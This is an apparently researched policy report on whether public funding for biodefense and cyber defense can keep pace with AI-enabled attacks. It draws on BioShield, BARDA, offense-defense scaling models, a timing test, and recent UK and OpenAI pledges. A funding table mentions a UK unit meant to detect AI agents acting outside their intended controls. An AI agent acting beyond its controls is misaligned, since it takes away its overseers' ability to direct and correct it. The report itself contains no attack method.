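# Can publicly funded defenses keep pace with AI-enabled attacks? Evidence from biodefense

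## What would it mean for defense to keep pace?

Artificial intelligence can make some attacks easier to carry out, and much of the concern is about biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. One response is to pay for defenses such as vaccines, respirators, disease monitoring, and tools that find and repair software flaws. It is an open question whether publicly funded defenses can arrive soon enough and reach enough people to offset what attackers gain.

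Some evidence supports the worry about biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that these models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning an improvement in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system. This finding is weak, but governments will often have to decide whether to spend money based on findings no stronger than this.

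Biodefense is the closest long precedent for publicly funded defense against AI-enabled attacks. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, which included letters containing anthrax, the US government concluded that it lacked drugs and vaccines against the agents terrorists might use. Companies had little reason to make them because the diseases are so rare that there is hardly anyone to sell to. The government has paid for them ever since.

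### How the United States buys medical countermeasures

A medical countermeasure is a drug, vaccine, diagnostic or device for use against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. The US Department of Health and Human Services runs most of the civilian effort to obtain them, mainly through its Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to commit the government to buying countermeasures that have almost no other customer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) describes the program's terms. The government may sign a contract, with a fixed quantity and price, up to ten years before it expects delivery. A company can receive up to half of the contract's value before delivery, as it meets agreed development milestones, and the rest depends on delivery. The government can buy a product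 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved. Before BioShield money can go to a product, however, the Department of Homeland Security must issue a material threat determination, a formal finding that the agent in question threatens national security. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) reports 17 such threats. ASPR (2024) put BioShield funding over the program's first 20 years at more than $12 billion.

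The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for the late stages of development, which are large clinical trials, the move from small batches to factory production, and the application for FDA approval. Congress created it in 2006 in response to perceived problems with BioShield purchasing. BARDA also manages the BioShield contracts, so one agency now handles both push funding, which pays for research as a company does it, and pull funding, which pays for a finished product. The two overlap in practice because BioShield makes milestone payments to companies before they have anything to deliver.

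The Strategic National Stockpile, created in 1999, is the federal reserve of medicines, vaccines and supplies for emergencies. *Strategic National Stockpile Overview* (Christie 2026), a presentation by a stockpile official, values the inventory at about $11.6 billion. The federal government mainly stocks products that are not sold commercially and expects states to stock those that are. In an emergency, state, local and tribal authorities request supplies, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services decides whether to send them. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron 2023) reports that the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response plans to deliver ready-packed containers anywhere in the country within 12 hours of that decision. These containers hold less than 5% of the stockpile's contents. State and local authorities must then distribute the supplies to the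 people who need them.

The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) is an interagency body that sets countermeasure needs and priorities. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) established it in 2006, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. Its members include the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FDA, and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) explains how a threat becomes a priority. Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies assess what adversaries might do, specialists in human and animal health consider where a new pathogen could emerge, and PHEMCE weighs both against the potential for a public health emergency. ASPR describes the mission as preparing for "highly unlikely events". PHEMCE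 advises on what the stockpile should contain, but the HHS Secretary decides and Congress provides the funding.

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) describes how a medical countermeasure is usually developed and bought. The National Institutes of Health pays for basic research and early trials. BARDA takes over the most promising candidates, and BioShield money covers the last stages of development and the first purchases. Once the FDA has approved the product, it can move to the stockpile's own annual budget, which has to cover storing products and replacing expired doses.

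The antitoxin for botulism, a paralysis caused by botulinum toxin, has completed the whole process. The department signed a BioShield contract for it in June 2006 and eventually committed $476 million to 200,000 doses, which entered the stockpile before the FDA approved them. In fiscal year 2025, ASPR moved the product from BioShield's budget to the stockpile's, and it expects replenishment to cost about $277 million through 2029.

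### The offense-defense balance

Spending on defense has to be judged against spending on attack. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Military scholars have often expressed it as a fixed ratio. For example, if it takes $3 million of offense to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. In the cases they model, more spending by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

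Their software example shows why. A program contains some number of flaws, *N*. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of those is the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has not found:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

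With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws that only the attacker knows (expected) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, and the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both search more, the defender misses fewer flaws, so a smaller share of what the attacker finds is usable. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early phase gap exploitation and the later one defensive saturation. They find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. A wall along a whole border, for example, is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around half a wall.

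This result describes what happens when both sides increase their effort together, so it isn't a reason for a weak defender to save its money. If the attacker stays at three units of effort, a defender who goes from three to five cuts the number of flaws the attacker can expect to gain from 2.1 to 1.5. Growth on both sides is relevant to AI because better tools for finding flaws act like extra effort, and both sides can use them.

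For simplicity, the software model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that effort yields discoveries at a constant rate until the flaws run out. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender, since two sides with similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. The second assumption matters more. Real software changes constantly, so a defender reaches saturation only by finding flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

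The model also assumes that the defender will spend money on defense. Murphy and Stone (2025) object in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies won't, or will do so too late. They call these companies trailing-edge organizations, meaning those that adopt security measures late because they lack money, staff or attention. Such a company stays at the low end of the defensive scale while its attackers move up their own scale.

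For other kinds of conflict, Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for the pattern:

- Full coverage of any one point of attack stops the attack there.
- At some level of spending the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level, gaps remain for the attacker to exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at any.

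Missile defense probably does not meet the condition on full coverage. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that survives hits. If each side fires ten, five missiles get through on average, and if each side fires a hundred, fifty do. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can pack interceptors densely enough to stop every missile, and they would start to interfere with each other before reaching that density.

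Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result should not be read as a forecast that biodefense will eventually succeed with enough money. Full coverage seems to be the doubtful condition in biodefense too. A vaccine or antitoxin typically protects against one agent or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose a different agent. A threat-agnostic defense, which works against many threats, including unknown ones, comes closer to full coverage. For example, a respirator or an air filter blocks one route of infection whatever the pathogen, but it does nothing about agents that spread by other routes.

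### A timing test

The scaling argument leaves out timing. A defender who would win at full investment can still lose by arriving late, and AI sets a rough deadline. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. Toner observes that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls fast. An ability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip "only a couple of years" later. Toner argues that trying to keep such an ability out of everyone's hands forever would require ever more intrusive controls and would still fail, and proposes using the buffer to prepare instead. *Societal Adaptation to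 Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm that a given capability causes at a given level of availability, and Toner added the idea that this preparation has a deadline.

This suggests a simple test. Defense keeps pace if the time to recognize a threat, fund a defense, develop it and deploy it is no longer than the adaptation buffer:

recognize + fund + develop + deploy ≤ adaptation buffer

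The figures below only illustrate how the test works. They assume a 12-month buffer, and the split between stages is a guess. The ten years for the vaccine match the longest lead time that BioShield contracts allow.

| Months (illustrative) | Software fix | Respirator stockpile | New vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Fund | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Develop | 1 | 0 | 84 |
| Deploy | 2 | 9 | 18 |
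| **Total** | **4** | **18** | **120** |
| Against a 12-month buffer | 8 months to spare | 6 months late | 108 months late |

The software fix passes easily. The respirators fail only because finding the money takes six months, and they would arrive exactly on time if a government had set the funds aside beforehand. The vaccine would still be 66 months late even if its development time were halved, and 96 months late if the buffer were doubled. A defense that slow can pass only if most of the work is done before the threat appears. This is the argument for general-purpose vaccine technology that developers can adapt quickly to a new pathogen, which ASPR lists among BARDA's aims.

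Toner sees two ways to gain time for defensive work. Developers can keep the newest models private for a while, which delays wide availability, and better forecasts can let the work start before a capability has fully arrived. According to Toner, AI models were by 2025 already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that defensive work should begin.

Recognition is harder than its single line in the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed. In the test, waiting lengthens the first stage, and acting early risks devoting the remaining stages to the wrong product.

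The test also simplifies in ways that make it too strict. Stages can overlap, as when a company builds a factory before approval, so adding them up may overstate the delay. Attackers also need time to turn a capability into an attack, especially in biology, where they need materials and a laboratory as well as instructions. But the buffer may be shorter than anyone planned for. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

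### Three meanings of keeping pace

Whether defense keeps pace depends on what it must achieve in time. That could be developing a product, protecting enough people, or making harm lower than it would otherwise have been.

Whether a defense exists is the easiest thing to check, and official accounts of biodefense rely on it. ASPR reports that BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances by March 2026. This count measures scientific and industrial output, but it includes products for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as for deliberate attack. It doesn't measure how many doses exist or whether anyone could get one in time.

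To protect people, someone has to buy enough of the product, keep it usable and get it to those at risk. The American program falls short by its own account. ASPR states that appropriations "have never been sufficient" to meet all PHEMCE requirements, and estimates a shortfall of $33.5 billion over five years if funding stays flat. Getting a product to its users is also a problem in software, even though copying a fix costs almost nothing. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release.

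Reducing harm is the purpose of funding these defenses, but it is the hardest result to establish because it requires estimating what would have happened without them. Casualty counts alone can't provide that estimate. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objected to an argument that drew reassurance from the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. He argued that these deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance, because they also depend on how many people choose to attack. A year without attacks may mean that the defenses deterred someone or that nobody was trying, and a bad year might have been far worse without the defenses. The Congressional Research Service listed the difficulty of telling how much safer BioShield had made the country as one reason Congress might stop funding it.

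A defense can reach these finishes at very different times. If the respirators in the table went to hospital staff and power-plant workers first, they would start to reduce harm well before month 18. A vaccine approved in time could still reach most people too late if production is slow.

### Limits of the comparison

The record comes mostly from the United States, which relied on private drug companies, a single national regulator and a legislature that now sets the budget year by year. Some of the delays may come from those arrangements more than from anything inherent in biodefense. A country that makes its own vaccines, or buys jointly with its neighbors, could do better or worse. The civilian figures also leave out the Pentagon's countermeasure programs, which have supplied some of the candidates that BARDA later developed.

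Deliberate biological attacks are also rare. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that the United States had seen no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism since 2001. Most evidence on how the stockpile works in practice therefore comes from other emergencies. Kuiken and Gottron list hurricanes, the H1N1 influenza pandemic, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, and the stockpile's smallpox vaccine was used in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease. These episodes are good evidence on whether supplies exist and reach people, but poor evidence on how the defenses would fare against an enemy, who could find out what the government has failed to stock and plan an attack around it.

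## What are governments being asked to pay for?

Most current proposals rest on the idea, which predates today's AI systems, that the danger from a new technology depends partly on which other technologies exist when it arrives. A country that can already filter its indoor air and produce new vaccines quickly has less to fear from engineered pathogens than one that acquires the same defenses ten years later. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this idea to propose differential technological development, a strategy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues reworked the strategy into a principle for research funders and regulators, which they called differential technology development. They recommended influencing the timing of technologies so that the ones that reduce risk come before the ones that add to it.

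Slowing technology down is more contentious than speeding up defenses, because it can require a great deal of control. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that if destructive technology became widely available, the only protection might be mass surveillance or a single dominant world power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, emphasized speeding up defenses. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* introduced the label d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, and called for a broad research program on technologies that protect people without putting a central authority in charge, since a heavy-handed response to new dangers could itself concentrate power or erode democracy.

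### The case for public money

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, draws on both ideas. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects project proposals for preparing the United States for advanced AI. Its foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, rests on the claims that a government can change the order in which technologies arrive and that industry has too little reason to do so itself.

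IFP thinks the order in which offensive and defensive abilities arrive is especially open to influence with AI. The most capable models are general-purpose, so attackers and defenders can often use the same ability. AI also improves fastest in fields with plenty of data and few slow physical steps. Releasing a dataset or removing a bottleneck can therefore speed up one application, perhaps enough for a defensive ability to arrive before the offensive one.

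IFP's precedents are American. The Human Genome Project put gene sequences in the public domain, which helped prevent companies from broadly patenting them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Operation Warp Speed combined financial incentives for manufacturers, coordination across the government and faster regulation. It produced a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed by IFP's estimate. IFP grants that AI has a wider range of uses than any technology in its examples, and expects that shaping AI will take both old and new methods.

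AI companies have some reason to stop people from misusing their models. But much of the damage from a successful attack would fall on the public, so the companies may spend far less on prevention than the public would want. IFP also sees no "iron law" that makes defensive abilities grow in step with offensive ones.

IFP argues that accelerating defense may be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can quickly deploy the same abilities that automate attacks. But it says parts of biosecurity "appear offense-dominant", meaning that the attacker has the advantage. IFP still wants governments to speed up flexible vaccine platforms and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in occupied rooms. However, it expects their deployment to be slow compared with the worst pandemics, so it concludes that some biological capabilities also need limits on access. It favors having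 companies that make DNA to order check the requested sequences and verify their customers. Toner's objection to nonproliferation concerned AI models, whereas screening DNA orders controls a physical material and so does not depend on keeping the models out of circulation.

IFP also worries about spending too early. Formal verification, for example, means proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. In 2025 IFP judged that doing this for all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI could suddenly make it affordable. In such cases, IFP would have governments first fund ways to measure AI progress and fix their slow software procurement, so that they can act once the price falls. It would use the adaptation buffer in a similar way. If developers saw dangerous biological abilities in early versions of a model, that could trigger a build-up of protective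 equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens.

The collection began with 16 proposals, nine of which concern scientific progress more than security. IFP included these deliberately, arguing that the original idea of differential technology development considers only the risks of new technologies and neglects what people lose when useful ones arrive late. Only one of the seven security proposals, a plan to detect outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, is mainly about biology. The others deal with software flaws, the security of AI developers, and ways to check the behavior of AI models and hardware.

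In January 2026 IFP invited a second round of proposals, saying that major new funding was already arriving and that philanthropies and officials were asking it where the money should go. For biological defense it suggested air disinfection, nasal sprays that physically block infection, and a nonprofit clearinghouse for weak warning signs, such as suspicious chatbot logs and flagged DNA orders. IFP offers authors $10,000 for a published plan, along with introductions to philanthropic funders. The first round had by then inspired a billion-dollar program at the National Science Foundation, though for new kinds of research organization rather than defense. On the security side, someone who had proposed automated code repair had won philanthropic grants to explore founding a nonprofit.

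### The British package

In October 2026 the British government promised public money for several defenses of this kind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the first five items below on October 24. The government added the last two in the Budget four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

| Item | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments |
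| Other biosecurity | £65m | Strengthen disease surveillance and develop countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Test AI models and develop technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | Find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Use AI agents in cyber defense |
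| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detect and respond to AI agents acting outside their intended controls |
| Cyber security for public services | £24m | Improve protection at hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| **Total** | **£479m** | |

The press usually gives a larger figure than the table's total. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, put the original package at more than £600 million, and Koopman put the final one at more than £700 million. The difference is mostly industrial policy, such as £18 million for a chip design academy and an extra £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. Even the table's total is a broad measure of defense, because it includes testing AI models and a unit that deals with out-of-control AI systems. Biological and cyber defense alone come to £319 million, split almost equally.

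The AI Biosecurity Lab is the largest new item. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defense laboratory, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. The government values the lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute research, expertise and access to their tools, which the government has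 not valued.

A company's credits pay only for the use of its own models, so the lab has to cover salaries, laboratory equipment and clinical trials with the £100 million in public funds or with money from the philanthropic donors the government hopes to attract. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the companies' share is not cash, and compared it to Nvidia's pledge earlier that month of $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research. Stan added that the announcement named no director, site or start date for the lab, and gave no period over which it would receive the £100 million.

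Details of the cyber items are also undecided. The Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security companies, and the government will look into a regulatory sandbox where firms could try out AI security agents under supervision. The Treasury has not set a date for deploying the tools or publicly decided how far they may act without human oversight. Plans for the Shield predate October. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* covered an earlier announcement in which the security minister, Dan Jarvis, called on AI companies to help the government build it.

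### American requests and OpenAI's offers

In the United States, one of the more prominent requests comes from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel based at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In 2021 it proposed an Apollo Program for Biodefense, a national effort to develop the technologies needed against all biological threats, whatever their source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update from July of that year, makes AI the program's sixteenth technology priority and asks for investment in:

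- disease surveillance and forecasting across human, animal, plant and environmental data;
- diagnostics and the discovery of countermeasures;
- microbial forensics, which tries to establish where a pathogen came from and whether someone engineered it;
- ways to mark and trace biological sequences that AI has designed;
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release;
- screening of DNA orders that can adapt to AI-designed sequences.

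The Commission counts the ability to test models for biological risk as a defensive technology, and says the country has "woefully underinvested" in it. It addresses governments at all levels, industry and international partners, but does not say who should pay for any of the six items, and gives no amount or timetable for them.

OpenAI is also asking governments for money, while offering access to its models. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery, and the following month it launched Rosalind Biodefense. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the program as expanded access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners. Under this arrangement, which OpenAI calls trusted access, the company monitors use and can later narrow or withdraw access. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research,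 the kind that makes pathogens more harmful. OpenAI will also supply its models through the program to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which has British government funding.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published in June, proposes that the company supply models, evidence and support for work on countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and emergency planning. It asks governments to fund places to test and validate the results, modernize their procurement, and support manufacturing and surge capacity (the ability to raise production quickly in an emergency). The plan acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and factories. It doesn't give a cost for OpenAI's contribution or the governments' share.

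A much larger offer, for cyber defense, followed on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The program, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, starts with American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Many of these are probably what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organizations. As with the credits for the British lab, much of the $1 billion consists of the company's own products.

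OpenAI has also bought shares in companies that develop defenses. In November 2025 it led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a startup that wants defenses to grow at least as fast as attackers' ability to misuse AI models. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI had backed Valthos, a biosecurity software startup, a month earlier. Equity pays for development, as push funding does, but the startup still has to find customers for its products.

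### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, made a separate pledge of $1 billion on March 24, 2026 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). The Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum covers four programs: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community projects. It includes early investments toward a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, for which the Foundation has given no end date.

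Even the resilience program covers more than defense against attacks. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the program and also advises IFP on *The Launch Sequence*, divides it into biological resilience, cyber resilience, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across the program, but he did not say how much would go to each area. For biology, he prioritizes measures that do not depend on the specific threat, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. For cyber defense, the Foundation expects to focus on important organizations that have fewer resources than large companies.

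One recipient is SecureBio, which is working on an early-warning system for pathogens of any kind. It also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risk. SecureBio states in *building a three day early warning* that the grant will not influence what it publishes about any company's models, and that the Foundation agreed to this principle.

The Foundation's other grants show that its headline figure is a poor guide to its spending on defense. In April it announced $100 million for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. In September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share another $50 million for services, culture and local journalism. Together these grants come to at least $275 million, about twice the figure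 Zaremba gave for the whole resilience program.

### Spent, promised and requested

Almost all of the money described above has only been promised. The grant to SecureBio, the grants for code repair and the investments in startups are furthest along. The largest of these with a disclosed amount is the $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, funded by OpenAI and other investors. The requests to governments do not include any amounts.

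Promising to develop a defense is also different from promising to buy it, as under BioShield, or to maintain it afterward. The table shows which of the new proposals include a buyer or user and a budget for upkeep.

| Proposal | Status | Buyer or user of the finished defense | Budget for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Promised: £100m in cash, up to £200m in credits and support | Public agencies are partners; no buyer named | None named |
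| Other UK biosecurity | Promised: £65m | None named | None named |
| UK Cyber Shield and NERV Centre | Promised: £130m | Infrastructure, public bodies and industry as users | None named |
| UK public-service cyber security | Promised: £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities | None named |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Promised: $1bn in subsidized tools and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks and nonprofits | None named after the subsidy |
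| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | More than $130m being finalized when announced | None named | None named |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Model access on offer; government funding requested, no sum | Governments in general | None named |
| Apollo Program update | Requested, no sum | None named | None named |

Most of the cyber proposals identify who will use the defense, while most of the biological ones cover only development. None of them sets aside money to keep a finished defense working. The Treasury said the AI Economics Institute will receive £23 million over three years, but it did not say how many years the money for the security items in its package has to last. The PHEMCE multiyear budget, by contrast, estimates the cost of replacing countermeasures as well as developing them.

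Some philanthropic funding is closer to buying finished products. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators and similar equipment for critical infrastructure workers. Coefficient Giving is now looking for more projects in respiratory protection and air disinfection, including ways to deploy existing equipment at short notice.

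## Why do private firms underinvest, and did a guaranteed government buyer fix it?

With Project BioShield, American officials tried to supply what most of the new proposals for biological defense lack, a buyer for the finished product.

### Why the market fails

A countermeasure helps many people who never pay for it. If a city has enough anthrax vaccine to limit the damage from an attack, an attacker has less reason to strike there, and everyone in the city is safer. The manufacturer can't charge residents for that added safety, and each resident does better by letting others pay.

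Demand also comes at the wrong time. Hardly anyone wants botulism antitoxin in an ordinary year. After an attack, many people would pay almost anything for it, but a company that starts work then will finish years too late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, notes in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that large drug companies may prefer to invest in more profitable products. It cites a 2016 study for the Pentagon, which found that the department would not buy enough doses, at high enough prices, to make up for what a large manufacturer could earn elsewhere.

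That leaves the government as the only large customer, and it can bargain harder once a company has spent its money. Suppose a company has spent $300 million developing a vaccine and can make the doses for another $50 million. If the government offers $60 million, the company is better off accepting, although it loses $290 million overall. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects this may never start development, even if today's officials intend to pay a fair price, because different officials may be in charge when the vaccine is ready.

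*Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec, 2013) lists what a company would want to know before entering this market: the quantity, the likely profit, whether Congress will reliably provide the money, who is liable for side effects, and how the FDA will judge a drug's effect on people when researchers can test it only in animals.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. A company expects to spend $300 million on development, has a 30% chance of technical success, and will receive $1 billion if it succeeds and the government buys. Its expected payment is:

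chance of success × chance of purchase × contract value

If the purchase is certain, the expected payment is 0.3 × 1 × $1 billion, or $300 million, which just covers the cost. If the company thinks the purchase has a 60% chance of happening, the expected payment falls to $180 million.

The delay before revenue arrives makes the problem worse. If the company could earn 10% a year on other projects, a dollar that arrives in eight years is worth about 47 cents today. Discounting also reduces the costs' present value, but by less, because the company pays them throughout the eight years. The table assumes it spreads them evenly.

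| Illustrative case ($ millions) | Expected payment | Development cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain purchase | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 60% chance of purchase | 180 | 300 | −120 |
| Certain purchase, discounted | 140 | 200 | −60 |
| 60% chance of purchase, discounted | 84 | 200 | −116 |

To break even after discounting, the company would need a contract of about $1.4 billion if it trusted the government to buy, and about $2.4 billion if it didn't. That doubt would add nearly $1 billion to the price, and the government would get nothing extra for it.

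The example somewhat overstates costs, because a real company would stop spending on a product that failed early. But according to figures Kadlec cites, 43% of failures happen in the last and largest phase of clinical trials, and another 23% happen after the company has applied for a license. The 30% chance of success is generous, since about one candidate in six from the 50 largest drug companies gets through clinical trials.

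### What BioShield promised, and what it left out

In 2004, Congress gave BioShield $5.6 billion in a single appropriation meant to last ten years. The department could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected the FDA to license the product, and Congress raised that limit to ten years in 2013. The contract fixed the quantity and price in advance, so the government could not drive the price down after the company had invested. The company also did not have to guess whether a later Congress would provide the money, because it was already in an account. In the example, BioShield moves a company from the 60% cases toward the certain ones.

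Kadlec points out that the guaranteed buyer reduced the market risk but not the technical risk. The company could still fail, and it would receive at least half of the contract's value only on delivery. The discounted example loses $60 million even when the purchase is certain.

BioShield paid mainly for finished products. The most expensive stage of the work, which people in the industry call the "valley of death", came between early research and that purchase. A large drug company can fund this stage with profits from its other products, but large companies had little interest in countermeasures. Many of the companies that did want the contracts were small, with few other products and little money.

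BARDA's push funding helped fill this gap. If the agency covers $200 million of the $300 million in the example, the company's own discounted cost falls to $67 million. The company can then expect to gain $73 million if the purchase is certain, and still $17 million if the chance of purchase is 60%.

The drawback is that the government also pays for failures. In the example, it would get nothing for its $200 million seven times out of ten. Failure costs the buyer much less under pull funding. When the department canceled an $879 million anthrax vaccine contract with a small company called VaxGen in 2006, it lost only about $2 million. Larsen's *Project Bioshield 2006-2016* describes the program's early mistakes as "all pull, no push" and its later ones as the reverse, and concludes that a program needs both.

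BARDA's push funding for development came largely from BioShield, the pull fund for purchases. Congress moved $1.8 billion from BioShield to BARDA between 2009 and 2013, about a third of the original $5.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress took another $466 million for basic research, pandemic flu and small budget cuts. The fund had money to spare because the department had been committing about $330 million a year to purchases, less than the $560 million Congress had planned. The transfers may well have helped companies overall, since too few products were ready to buy, but they also showed companies that Congress could take back money it had set aside.

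### How reliable was the buyer?

The ten-year fund expired in 2013, and Congress has since paid for BioShield year by year. For 2014 it provided $255 million, less than half the annual average it had authorized. It also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services move up to $1.4 billion of BioShield money to BARDA over five years, so in principle all $255 million could have gone to development.

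Developers told Congress that a multiyear fund helped them persuade their own managers and outside investors. The Congressional Research Service noted in reply that the Pentagon and NASA make complex, multiyear purchases on annual budgets. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a large defense contractor has other government work to support it if one program slips, and a small biotechnology company may not. The Service also saw a drawback in the old multiyear fund, because the longer money goes unspent, the more likely a later Congress is to use it for something else.

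The programs' legal authority has been less stable than their funding. Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), which created BARDA, in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. Its core authorities expired in 2023. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), the lapse created uncertainty for health agencies, private companies and countermeasure supply chains. On November 24, 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew the law. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, about six weeks after its introduction, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

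The department kept buying after the law lapsed. In March 2026, for example, it awarded a contract of about $54 million for a product in its smallpox defenses (Baker, 2026, *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*). The harm from the lapse is more likely to be in projects that companies decide not to start, which are hard to count.

The government's reversal on mRNA vaccines was more abrupt. These vaccines give the body genetic instructions for making a fragment of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. In May 2025, HHS revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its other mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended contracts with Emory University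 and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several others, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. A few projects in their final stages could finish, but BARDA would start no new mRNA projects.

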